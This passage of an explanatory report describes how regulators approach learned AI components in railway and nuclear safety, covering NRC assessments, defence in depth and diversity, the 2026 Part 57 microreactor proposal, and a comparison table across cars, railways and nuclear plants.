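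False alarms are safer on a train than on an aircraft, but they still cost money and delay passengers. Real collisions with obstacles are rare, so developers have few examples to learn from. In the European Union, independent assessors check a train's safety case, and then the EU Agency for Railways or a national authority has to authorise the train before it enters service. A railway company therefore has to collect the evidence for a learned system before using it to carry passengers.

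### Cooling a reactor that has shut down

A reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel keeps giving off heat. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that had been producing 3,000 MW of heat still produces about 30 MW, enough to boil 13 kg of water every second. Its safe state therefore requires working cooling, possibly for months. Serious accidents are rare, so engineers have to study them mainly with experiments and physics simulations, and a learned component has little real accident data to train on.

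In June 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to assess whether its rules could accommodate AI. The assessment, published in October 2024, covers its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and finds the framework "generally sufficient", though some areas need clarification. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, counts 71 guides with potential gaps. Many of the gaps arise because a guide assumes that a person will carry out a test or operate the equipment.

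According to Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear regulations generally do not prescribe a method of calculation, and they require physics-based models in only two areas. One is emergency core cooling, where the operator must show, among other things, that the metal around the fuel stays below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) after a loss of coolant. The other is fracture toughness, which matters because radiation makes a reactor vessel's steel more brittle. This requirement appears narrower than the one described by Grosvenor and colleagues, who say that the assessment expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. A surrogate trained on past simulations could help find the worst cases, but on its own it would not satisfy a rule that requires a physics-based model.

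Elsewhere the problem is a lack of guidance on how to judge a learned model. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* lists recommendations for new guides on data quality, systematic testing and fail-safe design. A year later, the NRC working group that Dennis describes preferred new guidance to new regulations, and did not want to rely on the existing industry standards for AI. The NRC and two national laboratories are preparing a mock application to find out what a real one would have to contain. NRC's *AI/ML Evaluation Framework* (2025) describes the system the application covers, which purifies the liquid sodium in an advanced-reactor test facility and uses a physics-based method to diagnose faulty parts and sensors.

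### Diversity and defence in depth

Reactor protection systems often have four identical channels, and any two can shut the reactor down. This works well against worn-out parts, which rarely fail together, but not against a software fault, which all four channels share. The established defence is *diversity*, or adding a second system with different sensors, technology or designers. NRC rules, for example, require pressurised water reactors to have equipment that is diverse from the main shutdown system and can start the backup water supply if the shutdown system fails.

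*Defence in depth* adds successive layers of protection. The control system keeps the reactor within its normal range, the protection system shuts it down if control fails, emergency cooling removes the heat, and the containment building holds in radioactive material if the fuel is damaged. Engineers design each layer assuming that the previous ones may have failed. As a backup to a neural network, a simple temperature limit in separate hardware would add more diversity than a second network.

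In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators apply this reasoning to AI. They say no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance. They suggest using conventional systems to limit what the component can do, so that trust depends on the architecture. The paper sets out principles and is not binding guidance.

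The three regulators also describe how a learned component can weaken safety without being part of a safety system. For example, if it recommends less maintenance on a turbine, the turbine trips more often, and some of those trips also shut down the reactor. Each extra shutdown is another chance for the protection system to fail, as with a learned controller that triggers its backup more often.

### The 2026 proposal for microreactors

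Microreactors produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts. One hour after shutdown, a reactor that had been producing 10 MW of heat would give off only about 0.1 MW, which some designs can lose without pumps. In May 2026, the NRC proposed a faster route to approval for such reactors in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), known as Part 57. The NRC expects to be able to issue an operating licence 6 to 12 months after accepting a complete application.

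To qualify for the NRC's proposed microreactor framework, a reactor may hold at most 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material, and an accident may expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. That dose is about the same as from one abdominal CT scan. The NRC can accept less evidence because the worst outcome is limited, much as aviation allows a lower assurance level for a less severe failure.

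NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants include remote or autonomous operation and would adjust staffing rules for reactors whose operators have less to do. The NRC asked for comments on this part of the proposal. Autonomous operation does not require a learned component, and the NRC's summary of the main provisions does not mention AI. Limits on each reactor do not remove the risk of a shared fault, because if a manufacturer installs the same controller in a hundred reactors, one error could affect all of them.

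The comment period closed on 15 June, and a presidential order requires a final rule by 23 November 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC called that data rule its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. This implies that Part 57 was still a proposal when the data rule was finalised.

For large plants, too, most work on AI concerns advice and monitoring. A project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought regulators and operators together to discuss AI in plant operations. One option they considered was checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

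| | Cars | Railways | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Usually a stop, though a stationary car may be hit | A stop, with exceptions such as a fire in a tunnel | Shutdown with continued cooling |
| Data available | Tens of millions of driverless miles, including crashes | Long service records, but few examples of obstacles | Long service records, but very few serious accidents |
| Approving body | US: manufacturers certify themselves, and some states issue permits. EU: type-approval authorities | EU: the Agency for Railways or national authorities | National regulators, such as the NRC |
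| Accepted evidence | Safety processes, tests, assurance cases and road records | Fail-safe design, proved rules and independently assessed safety cases | Physics-based analysis, tests, diversity and defence in depth |
| Learned components in safety functions | In daily use for perception in driverless taxis | Research and trials of obstacle detection | Very limited, with most work still in research |
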